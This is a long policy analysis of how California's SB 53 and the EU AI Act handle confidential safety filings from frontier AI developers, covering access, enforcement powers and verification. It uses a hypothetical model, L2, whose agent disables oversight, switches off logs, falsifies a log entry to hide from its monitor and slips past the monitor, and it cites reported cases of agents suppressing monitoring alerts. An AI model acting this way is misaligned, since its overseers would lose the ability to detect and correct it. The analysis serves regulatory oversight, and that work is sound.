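Several groups outside the AI Office may see a report, or parts of one:

- **The scientific panel.** This body of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. Its members must keep what they learn confidential. They do not automatically receive Model Reports, but they can ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider if they need it for their work.
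- **Contracted evaluators.** The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 78 covers them too.
- **National authorities.** A national regulator investigating a high-risk AI system may be unable to get the information it needs about the model inside it. It can then send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office has to supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

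The last group will usually get extracts. If a Dublin recruitment firm built its screening software on L2, an Irish regulator might need to know how L2 treats applicants, but not how often L2 tries to switch off a log at Larkfield. The Act is less clear about the Commission's other departments. A competition official might be very interested in a developer's six-month plans, and Article 78 does not expressly limit officials to using a filing for the purpose for which they received it.

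Under Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act, the Commission may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries that have signed an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models but do not regulate them, so neither clearly qualifies. A developer can still consent to the exchange or send either institute a copy itself.

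### Public requests in the EU

SB 53 exempts entire summaries from public records requests, but the EU has no equivalent rule for Model Reports. Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen, and any person or company based in the EU, can ask the Commission for a document it holds, including one that a company submitted. Applicants don't have to give a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend that deadline. It consults the company unless it is clear whether the document should be released.

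The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or international relations. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest outweighs the harm. If only part of a document falls under an exception, the applicant is entitled to the rest. Officials would have little difficulty justifying a decision to withhold the passage on L2's monitor, because it could help an attacker. They would find it harder to justify withholding the description of how Larkfield chose its outside evaluators.

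Access to a report depends heavily on whether officials must review it line by line. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice let the Commission presume that releasing documents from a cartel case would cause harm, without examining each one. In 2020 it refused to apply such a presumption to a clinical study that a drug company had submitted to the European Medicines Agency to get a medicine approved. The Court upheld the agency's decision to release the study with some passages removed.

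A Model Report resembles the clinical study more than the cartel file, because a company submits it routinely when it wants to sell something, whether or not anyone suspects it of wrongdoing. If the Commission opened an investigation into L2, the report could become part of a file more like the cartel's. No court seems to have decided the question for the AI Act. An applicant who is refused access can go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, whose staff can inspect the document.

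### Subpoenas, lawsuits and legislators

A records exemption applies to public records requests, which anyone can make for any reason. It does not automatically override the separate powers of courts and legislators to obtain documents. California's Public Records Act does not change the rules of discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. SB 53 also does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws (Section 5(c)).

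If a hospital sued Larkfield after an L2 agent shut down the hospital's computers, its lawyers would probably ask Larkfield for the summary, the assessment behind it and the Model Report. The need-to-know rule binds Cal OES, and Article 78 binds officials and others who apply the AI Act, but neither gives Larkfield a right to refuse. An American plaintiff could therefore obtain the Model Report from Larkfield even though European officials may not disclose it, and the report would probably be more useful than the Californian summary.

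Larkfield could also claim that the documents contain trade secrets, and a judge would then probably order the hospital's lawyers to keep them confidential. If company lawyers had commissioned the assessment to obtain legal advice, Larkfield might claim privilege over it. That could tempt developers to run sensitive assessments through their lawyers. But a court would look at the assessment's main purpose, and a company would find it hard to argue that this was legal advice if its published framework already required the assessment.

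The hospital could also subpoena Cal OES. California has a privilege for information that officials receive in confidence. It is absolute if a statute forbids disclosure. Otherwise, a judge has to weigh the need for secrecy against the needs of justice. Cal OES would argue that the need-to-know rule forbids disclosure, and the hospital would reply that the rule limits access but does not mention courts. The judge could read the summary in private before deciding. In a federal case under federal law, the state's privilege would not bind the court.

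Documents can become public later in the case, because California court records are open by default and a judge can seal an exhibit only after finding an interest that overrides public access. If the Attorney General attached a summary to a complaint, its secrecy would depend on that finding rather than on SB 53.

European courts can obtain filings as well. Since a 1990 ruling about a Dutch judge's investigation of fishing-quota fraud, the Commission has had to give national courts the documents they request unless it has overriding reasons to refuse. If Larkfield challenged a fine, the General Court would see the Commission's file and could keep sensitive parts from other companies that joined the case. A new directive on defective products, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, will let national judges order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a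 plausible case. Judges must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

A California legislative committee with subpoena power could demand the summaries from Cal OES, which might resist by citing the need-to-know rule. Legislators could also ask the State Auditor to examine how Cal OES handles the summaries. The auditor has a statutory right to see state agencies' records despite other laws but must keep confidential records confidential, so legislators would get the findings but not the documents. A 2010 agreement lets members of the European Parliament ask the Commission for confidential information. The Commission can restrict how they read it, for example by banning copies.

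### Copies held by other governments

California's exemption applies to requests under the state's Public Records Act. If Cal OES sent a summary to the FBI, a journalist could ask the FBI for it under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has no exemption written for SB 53 filings. The FBI could probably withhold most of the text, but it would have to rely on the general exemptions for confidential business information, law enforcement or national security.

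A copy sent to the California Legislature would change legal status. The Legislature is not covered by the Public Records Act but by a separate open records law with its own exceptions, which SB 53 does not mention. A careful official would therefore ask for a written promise of confidentiality before sending a summary anywhere.

Federal law has sometimes protected a particular kind of information regardless of who receives it. A California bill in LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session* describes the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies could share signs of a cyber threat with the government. The government could not use them for regulatory enforcement, and they were exempt from the federal records law. If Congress keeps the act in force, it might cover a vulnerability that L2 had found in someone's software, but it would probably not cover the number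 of times L2 switched off a log.

Other states will usually request information directly from the developer. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. A California agency would not have to obey an Alabama subpoena, and "state agencies" in subdivision (e) most naturally means California's own. From 2027, though, a developer that sends the same summary to California, New York and Illinois will have copies held under three different records laws, and the summary will be only as well protected as it is under the weakest of them.

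### Trade secrets, classified material and the store itself

A company doesn't usually lose a trade secret by giving it to a government that must keep it confidential, and it may be able to claim compensation if the government discloses it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker could have a property right in data it had sent to a federal agency under a statutory guarantee of secrecy, and that disclosing the data could be a "taking" for which the government had to pay. Developers could make the same argument if California published a summary.

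SB 53's redaction rules apply only to documents a developer publishes. They set out what the developer may redact and require it to keep the unredacted version for five years. The law has no such rules for the confidential summaries, but developers hardly need them, since they write the summaries themselves and can leave details out. A Model Report has a fixed list of contents, so the Code needs an express rule on redactions. That rule allows only the redactions that national security law requires.

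Some findings may be too secret for either office to receive. American law classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons no matter who produces it. If Larkfield tested whether L2 could help design a warhead, the results might be classified as soon as its staff wrote them down, and Cal OES and the AI Office could not receive them without special authorisation. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency that contracted with Larkfield to test L2 on secret work could therefore use the contract to keep the results from California officials.

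The filings also need protection from theft. A store of summaries from several developers would show a foreign intelligence service where each company's monitoring was weakest. SB 53 requires "all necessary precautions" but sets no security standard and no date for deletion. Article 78 is only somewhat more specific, requiring adequate cybersecurity and the deletion of what is no longer needed.

Both governments have failed to protect information of this kind before. In late 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and obtained documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval of their Covid-19 vaccine. Some appeared online weeks later, and the agency found that someone had altered part of the material. In June 2022 California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, accidentally exposed personal data of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits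 to carry concealed guns. Its staff had published a data dashboard without noticing that users could download the records behind it.

### One finding and its possible readers

Suppose that during Larkfield's logging failure of 14 July, the L2 agent had also falsified a log entry to hide the gap from its monitor. Something similar happened at OpenAI, which reported in early October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Bonta's complaint as quoted by the Associated Press.

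In California, who could read the finding would depend on Larkfield's judgment. If Larkfield decided that the deception showed materially greater catastrophic risk, it would have to send Cal OES an incident report by 29 July, and subdivision (e) would apply. Otherwise, the finding would appear only in the summary of 30 September, assuming Larkfield's assessment covered it. In the EU, the finding would appear in the Model Report of 22 September. The table covers copies held by the authorities, so "unclear" for a litigant does not refer to the copy that Larkfield might have to hand over.

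| Possible reader | California, in the summary | California, in an incident report | EU, in the Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of Cal OES or the AI Office | Yes, with a specific need to know | Yes | Yes |
| Outside experts working for that authority | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| California's Attorney General; national regulators in the EU | Unclear | Yes | Yes, but only parts relevant to their investigation |
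| The Governor; other departments of the Commission | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| State legislators; members of the European Parliament | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| US federal agencies | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| The UK's AI Security Institute | No | No | Unclear |
| A judge, in private | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An opponent in a lawsuit | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| A member of the public, on request | No | No | Unclear, and at most in part |

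## What an authority can do with a filing

Suppose that in Larkfield's August assessment of L2, the agent had tried to disable oversight in 60 of the 400 tasks (15%, against the company's threshold of 5%), and the monitor had missed 20 of those attempts. Larkfield reports both figures accurately, to the AI Office on 22 September and to Cal OES on 30 September. Cal OES can read the report closely and try to get more information from the company. The European Commission, which acts through the AI Office, can read the report closely, ask for more information, test the model, order a change or impose a fine, but each step takes time and L2 is already on sale.

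### Reading and asking in California

Under SB 53, Cal OES "shall review" the incident reports that developers send. For summaries of risk from internal use, the law requires the agency only to set up a confidential channel and protect the summaries it receives, which it could do without reading them.

According to the act's findings, incident reports need prompt attention because they let the government monitor, assess and respond when a model develops a dangerous ability. The summaries could do this before an incident, but the findings do not include that argument. The gap probably dates from September 2025, when legislators moved the assessments from company websites to a government portal without assigning anyone there to do the work outside experts could have done.

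Cal OES has no set next step after reading a summary, either. It can't require Larkfield to explain the 20 missed attempts, hand over the full assessment or let state staff run their own tests. It can ask, and Larkfield would have some reason to help because it deals with the agency every quarter, but Larkfield could also reply that its summary meets the legal requirements.

A general statute might give Cal OES more power. Sections 11180 and 11181 of California's Government Code let the head of a state department subpoena documents on matters within the department's jurisdiction, and the Attorney General uses this power in his investigations. Cal OES is an office within the Governor's office, so Larkfield could dispute that the Cal OES director heads a "department". It seems that no one has tested whether the statute covers Cal OES, and Cal OES is unlikely to be the first to try because it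 has no duty to read the summaries.

Cal OES is better placed to prepare for harm than to prevent it. If a summary disclosed that L2 could find flaws in the controllers of water-treatment plants, the agency could warn utilities, run an exercise and check that operators can work the valves by hand. It could do much less about a model that evades its developer's control, because only Larkfield can repair its own monitor. The summaries mostly concern internal use, where the risk of a model evading control is more prominent.

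The Governor has broader powers in a declared emergency, when the California Emergency Services Act lets him commandeer private property and use the state's full police power. The Act's examples of an emergency include cyberterrorism, and a Governor might try to use it to make a company switch off a model that was attacking hospitals. But the Act requires disaster or "extreme peril" to people and property, and poor results in a company's internal tests would fall well short of that standard.

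### When the summary is lawful and the news is bad

SB 53 requires a large developer to write its own limits, publish them and keep to them. It does not prohibit anyone from running or selling a dangerous model, so an alarming summary reveals a violation only if it shows that the company did not follow its own framework.

Whether the summary is evidence of a violation depends on how Larkfield worded that framework. If the framework requires unattended agents to stop once attempts to disable oversight exceed 5%, and 40 agents are still running overnight on 30 September, the summary is evidence of a violation. If it instead commits senior managers to review the results and take appropriate measures, Larkfield can comply by holding a meeting and deciding that its present measures are appropriate.

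The company could also change the limit. A developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so Larkfield could raise its limit from 5% to 20% on 1 September and publish the change and its justification on 1 October. Readers would see the new limit and the stated reason for it, but they might not know about the 60 attempts. Cal OES would know about them, but it has no power to reject the change.

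This results from the compromise behind the act. CalMatters described SB 53, which followed Newsom's veto of the stricter SB 1047, as a requirement for transparency instead of regulatory control. Legislators let companies set the limits because nobody in the state government was ready to do so.

### The Attorney General's penalty

Section 22757.15 makes a large frontier developer liable for a civil penalty if it

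- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the act requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement of the kind the act bans;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The civil penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover it, so Cal OES cannot fine anyone.

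The act does not define what counts as a single violation. On the simplest reading, each missing summary is one violation, so a company that sent nothing for a year on the default schedule would risk $4 million in penalties. If the company's framework promises to file summaries, an aggressive Attorney General might argue that each missing one also breaches the framework, which would double the figure.

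A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. Writing a two-page summary costs far less than that, so even a small penalty should persuade most companies to send something, but it gives them much less reason to make it informative. Whether a summary is "compliant" depends on the act, which does not specify what a summary must contain. The Attorney General would therefore have to persuade a judge that Larkfield's bare version falls short of a standard the act does not state.

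A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and the compulsory exchange of documents, which a company might fear more than the penalty. The Attorney General can also use other laws, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. California's unfair competition statute lets him ask a judge for an order against unlawful business practices, and public nuisance law lets him seek an end to a hazard that affects a whole community. His suit against OpenAI uses both laws. If he had the L2 summary, he could attach it to such a complaint and ask the court to make Larkfield stop running unattended agents. The judge would then decide, perhaps months later, based on the evidence about L2 and not merely because Larkfield had filed a worrying document.

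### The EU's power to ask and to test

In the EU, only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models, using its powers under Articles 91 to 94 and Article 101 of the AI Act. The procedure usually starts with a "structured dialogue", which the AI Office may open with the provider before each formal step. In practice this means meetings and letters about what officials want to know and what the company is prepared to do.

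Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents a provider must draw up under the Act and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act does not fix the length of the deadline.

Article 101 sets no separate fine for breaking a promise in the voluntary Code of Practice, so a signatory would not commit an offence merely by failing to send its Model Report. But the AI Office could demand the same evaluation results and risk estimates under Article 91, and refusing can lead to a fine. The same power applies to companies that never signed, such as Meta.

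The Commission has to connect its questions to compliance with the Act. It could ask how Larkfield chose the 400 tasks and why the monitor failed. It would have more difficulty asking about L3, an imaginary successor to L2, because a company becomes the "provider" of a model by placing it on the market, and Larkfield has not done that with L3. Officials could still argue that they need some facts about L3 to understand the risks of L2, for example if Larkfield built both from the same pre-training run.

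**Article 92** lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the answers under Article 91 are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risk at EU level. The Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out the evaluation. It may also demand access to the model through an application programming interface (the connection through which other software uses a model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

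That last phrase matters a great deal for L2. Officials using the ordinary interface would get the version that customers use, with its refusals and filters. To test whether the monitor catches an agent that disables logs, they would need the agent, the monitor and something like Larkfield's research cluster. The wording seems broad enough to cover all three, although a company might contest a request to recreate its internal systems for the government.

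The scientific panel can prompt these steps. Under Article 90, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. The second ground could cover a capable model trained with less computing power than the Act's threshold. After an alert, the Commission may choose to use its powers, but it must inform the Board first. The panel can base an alert on unpublished material, since its members can ask the Commission to obtain information for them.

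Companies that build products on someone else's model have a different route to the AI Office. Under Article 89, they can file a reasoned complaint that the model's provider has broken the Act. A hospital software firm whose L2 agent kept switching off its audit trail could report this to the AI Office without going through Larkfield.

### Restricting, withdrawing and fining

**Article 93** sets out what the Commission may require. It can ask a provider to

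- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The article calls these measures "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The first item oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duties specific to models with systemic risk. The Commission would therefore most naturally use the second item to make Larkfield repair its monitor, and that item depends on an evaluation. The third item has no such condition. Read literally, it would let the Commission restrict L2 based on Larkfield's own report if the Commission considered this necessary and appropriate. A court would probably ask why officials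 had not tested the model or tried a milder measure first.

If Larkfield offers during the dialogue to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Both sides would often prefer this, because Larkfield would avoid a public finding against it and officials would get the problem fixed sooner than through a contested decision.

A recall works only when the provider still controls the model. Larkfield hosts L2 on its own servers and could cut off European customers in an afternoon, but a company that has published its model's weights cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded. The article also gives the Commission less power over use inside a company. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the market, so none would stop Larkfield's engineers from running L2 internally. An order to reduce a risk might, if the Commission could tie it to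 a systemic risk at EU level.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's product-safety rules. The Commission must state its reasons and give the company at least 10 working days to respond, unless urgency makes this impossible. After an urgent measure, it must hear the company as soon as it can and review the measure. The company can challenge a decision in the EU's General Court. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so Larkfield would have to ask the court to suspend it.

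Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €4 billion could be fined up to €120 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant parts of the Act, fails to answer an Article 91 request properly, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure under Article 93. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

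The sequence might run as follows for the alarming version of L2. The intervals are guesses, except for the 10 working days.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | L2 goes on sale |
| 22 September | The full Model Report reaches the AI Office |
| 5 October | The Commission sends an Article 91 request about the monitor |
| 26 October | Larkfield replies |
| 9 November | After consulting the Board, the Commission requests access to L2 |
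| 23 November to 18 December | Independent experts test the model |
| 11 January 2027 | The Commission tells Larkfield what it intends to require and why |
| 26 January | Earliest date for the measure, after 10 working days for Larkfield's reply |

By then customers would have been using L2 for 147 days. In an emergency, the Commission could shorten the hearing and might skip the evaluation, but it would need strong evidence.

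### The Commission's first use of its powers

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and used the mildest first, sending binding requests for information in late August. Such a request is not an accusation of a breach, and the Commission may go no further if the answers are satisfactory.

No fine, withdrawal or recall under these articles appears to have become public by 4 December 2026. This is to be expected after four months, given the hearings the Act requires. The absence of public measures of this kind is also weak evidence of how active the AI Office has been. The Commission does not have to publish its requests, Article 78 limits what it can disclose about the answers, and a company that changes its safeguards during a structured dialogue may leave no public record.

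### What California may add

Newsom started the process of strengthening SB 53 with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September. It cites apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months. The Governor gave the Government Operations Agency, which oversees many of the state's administrative departments, until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to the law, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts:

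- embedding independent verification organisations (state-certified auditors) in the offices of large frontier developers;
- having such organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- adding loss-of-control incidents, such as the recent hackings, to the events that developers must report.

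The second item would directly affect the summaries. At present nobody outside the company has to check one before it reaches Cal OES.

The order also set deadlines for carrying out two laws Newsom had just signed. The state must publish criteria for verification organisations under SB 813 by 1 May 2027 and finish preparing a register of AI auditors under AB 1405 by 1 December 2027. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, an audit under SB 813 can count as evidence in a later lawsuit about harm but does not settle it.

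The agency's response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, covers more than the order's four questions. Newsom presented it on 18 November. Three of its proposals would change what the state receives.

First, licensed auditors would test models throughout development, with enough access to do it properly, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would bring California closer to the EU's Model Report and would go further in one respect, because regulators would get the evidence directly from the people who ran the tests. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence. The agency also wants California to consider assigning auditors to companies itself. A METR staff member had told a state Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the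 laboratories, according to CalMatters.

Second, developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. For Larkfield, that would presumably include the L2 agents that run experiments overnight. Officials could compare the figure from one quarter to the next, which they cannot do with a statement like "risk remains within acceptable limits". They would first need to define "automating AI development", because an engineer who asks L2 to fix one line of code is also using AI to develop AI.

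Third, the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and the definition would cover more kinds of incident. If it covered an agent that switches off its own monitoring, Larkfield would have to report July's logging failure by 16 July, 76 days before its summary is due.

Under other proposals, state officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News, relaying the Anadolu Agency, reports that the order would take effect at once while a court reviewed it, and that the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate the episode and update its safety guidance. According to CalMatters,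 the power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain a system itself. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down.

The alarming L2 summary might not meet that test. An agent that disables logs on a research cluster is worrying, but 60 attempts in a test are some way from an imminent catastrophe, and Larkfield's lawyers would argue that the company has not lost control of the agent if staff can still turn it off. The proposal that the state set baseline safety standards is more relevant to L2. If one of those standards capped the share of attempts a monitor may miss, a summary reporting 20 misses out of 60 would show a violation, even if Larkfield raised the threshold in its own framework. The Governor of California describes these standards as binding on all AI companies, while UA.News refers to major developers of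 advanced models, so it is unclear how many firms would have to meet them.

The state could also cap recursive self-improvement by limiting the computing power a company can devote to AI research done by AI systems, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Enforcing the cap would depend on the disclosures described above, and a developer near the limit would have a motive to classify its agents' work as something else.

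CalMatters' itemised account of the proposals lists none that would specify what the quarterly summary must contain or require Cal OES to read it. If legislators adopted the auditing proposals, officials might come to treat the summary as a cover note for the auditors' findings.

| Step | California now | California under the recommendations | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Duty to review incident reports, not summaries | Also auditors' unredacted findings | Model Reports; no deadline for reviewing them |
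| Ask | Informally; the Attorney General can subpoena | More routine disclosure, including computing power | Binding requests, Article 91 |
| Test | No power | Licensed auditors test on a continuing basis | Evaluations, Article 92 |
| Order | Only through a court | Emergency shutdown; cap on recursive self-improvement | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall, Article 93 |
| Fine | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court | No new maximum among the proposals in press accounts | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

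### How soon the law could change

Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to act quickly with the Legislature. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes him saying that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing authority.

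Some of the urgency comes from the state constitution. In a regular session, neither house may act on an ordinary bill until the 31st day after its introduction unless three-quarters of its members waive this rule. A bill introduced when legislators return on 7 December would become eligible for action on 7 January, three days after Newsom leaves office. The rule does not apply to special sessions. Ordinary bills also take effect the following January, so a law that Becerra signed in spring 2027 would normally start on 1 January 2028.

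Legislators can avoid that delay with an urgency clause, which takes a two-thirds vote. Wiblin writes that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so a united party could pass a law that takes effect as soon as it is signed. He argues that limits on recursive self-improvement need to be in place within nine months. Opponents could challenge the new powers in court, and a shutdown order or a cap on computing power would give a company much more reason to sue than a quarterly summary does.

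### Whether a filing without power is worth having

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected to relying on SB 53 before the act took effect. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) credits the act with holding developers to their own commitments but calls "mere transparency" insufficient. The objection is especially strong for the confidential summaries, because customers, journalists and investors can't see them and so can't use them to put pressure on a company. Only Cal OES may read the summaries, and it has no power to require anything. If L2 later caused a disaster, Larkfield could say it had warned the state, and the state would have to explain why it had done nothing.

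Defenders can answer that information is useful before anyone has the power to act on it. Ziosi and colleagues, who see SB 53 as a source of evidence for later rules, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may lock in methods that do not work, and rules written too late leave people exposed to serious harm. This is a good argument for the act as a whole but a weak one for the summaries, since the annual report on incidents omits them and Cal OES may not be free to show them to the Legislature. The September order lists publicly known events among its reasons and mentions no confidential filing. Cal OES advised on the November recommendations, and its staff may have drawn on what they had read, but there is no public sign that they did.

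The case for emergency planning is stronger when outsiders can act on the danger, as utilities could with flaws in their controllers. For this to work, someone has to read the summary, understand it and know whom to call. An expert interviewed by CalMatters (2025) thought the effect of SB 53 would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources.

Summaries may be most useful after something has gone wrong. If an L2 agent shut down a hospital's computers in November, Larkfield's summary of 30 September would prove that the company already knew its monitor missed one attempt in three. Investigators could use it to support a claim that Larkfield had been careless. Larkfield's lawyers would understand this when they drafted the next summary, and the act does not clearly require them to include the figure again.

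## Whether the authority can tell that a filing is true and complete

Larkfield decides how to test L2, runs the tests, keeps the records and writes the summary. Cal OES receives a page or two and has no right to see any of the underlying material. The AI Office receives far more, including sample transcripts, but almost all of it also comes from Larkfield.

A filing could mislead an official in several ways:

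- Larkfield writes that L2 tried to disable oversight in 11 tasks when the real number was 60.
- It reports the 11 attempts correctly but leaves out that the monitor missed two.
- It tests L2 only on easy tasks, or assesses nothing that quarter.
- It reports everything it knows, but L2 also switched off a log in May and nobody noticed.

A false number is probably the least likely flaw in a filing, since several people would have to go along with it and the test records would contradict it. The events of 2026 suggest that undetected behaviour is a serious problem, and no rule about honesty can fix it.

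### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban is not limited to published statements, so it should cover a summary sent to Cal OES.

The ban clearly covers a false number. Sixty attempts in 400 tasks would exceed Larkfield's 5% threshold and 11 would not, so the difference is material by the company's own standard. It is less clear whether the ban covers leaving out the monitor's two misses, because Larkfield has no duty under the ban to volunteer information. An omission violates the ban only if it makes something Larkfield did write misleading. "Our monitor detects attempts to disable oversight" would mislead a reader who did not know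 that the monitor missed two of 11. "Appropriate safeguards are in place" is closer to an opinion, and Larkfield could say that it sincerely held it. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by saying less in its filing.

The act also makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An honest figure from a spreadsheet that nobody checked might not be reasonable, and a carefully worded half-truth would not be in good faith. The act does not specify who must prove that the exception applies, though courts usually put that burden on the party relying on an exception.

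Reasonableness will be hard to judge without an agreed standard for testing. Committee staff at the California State Assembly noted in an analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Larkfield could defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one.

The ban also covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the company's framework. If Larkfield wrongly told Cal OES that no agent had ever opened a customer's files, the Attorney General would have to connect that statement to a catastrophic risk or to a promise in the framework.

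The main obstacle to enforcing the ban on false statements is that someone has to discover that a statement is false. Cal OES cannot demand the assessment, and SB 53 does not require Larkfield to keep the test records on which a summary is based. The ban probably works mainly by making lawyers cautious. Because a later lawsuit could expose the records, they would remove a false number from a draft, but they would have little reason to object to a vague sentence.

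The EU's fines for incomplete answers go further on omissions, but they apply only to formal requests for information. Under that rule, officials might have to request information formally before they could punish an omission from a Model Report.

### Employees who know what the tests found

The staff who ran Larkfield's August assessment would recognise a false number immediately. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report problems, and defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include the people who ran the 400 tasks and probably the engineers who maintain the monitor, but probably not an engineer on another team who noticed that logging had stopped. It would not include the outside firm that ran 100 more tasks, because the firm is not an employee.

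A covered employee may report information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

Cal OES is not on that list, so an employee who wants to warn the agency about a false summary would have to go through the Attorney General or rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. That law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, and SB 53 leaves it intact. It would not protect an engineer outside the safety team who thinks L2 is dangerous but sees no violation of the law.

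For those it covers, SB 53 offers strong protection:

- A company may not use a contract or policy to prevent these disclosures.
- If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.
- A judge deciding whether to issue a temporary order has to consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

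Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and report the concerns quarterly to its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

The secrecy of the summaries weakens this check. Anyone at Larkfield can read the public report on L2 and compare it with what they know. But perhaps only two lawyers and a compliance manager see the summary for Cal OES, since the act does not require the company to show it to the researchers whose work it describes. A researcher who has not read the summary cannot know that it is misleading. Larkfield could solve this by letting the safety team read each summary before filing it.

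It is also unclear how willing employees are to speak up. California has accused OpenAI of discouraging its employees from raising safety concerns, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The company did not respond to that accusation in the statement NPR quoted. A group of state attorneys general called on the company to protect employees from retaliation if they report harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reported.

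From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised totals of the employee reports his office has reviewed. The totals should give a first indication of whether covered employees are using these protections.

The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as current employees, so the outside firm's testers would have clearer protection in Dublin than in San Francisco.

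### Outside reviewers with access to unredacted material

An outside reviewer can read what a developer leaves out of its public documents. The best-known examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4, which its staff used heavily, would sabotage the company's work or safeguards. METR's reviewers had access to an unredacted version.

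Anthropic had concluded that the risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. METR agreed with this estimate but questioned some of the evidence and reasoning. In early 2026 it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again accepted the overall conclusion. Its concerns this time included that the model might have recognised some of the tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring.

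These reports cover much the same subject as the summaries of internal-use risk filed in California. A reviewer like METR could tell Cal OES whether a conclusion follows from the evidence and whether the redactions hide unfavorable findings. But a reviewer who sees only the report cannot easily tell whether Larkfield ran 400 tasks or ran 2,000 and reported the best 400.

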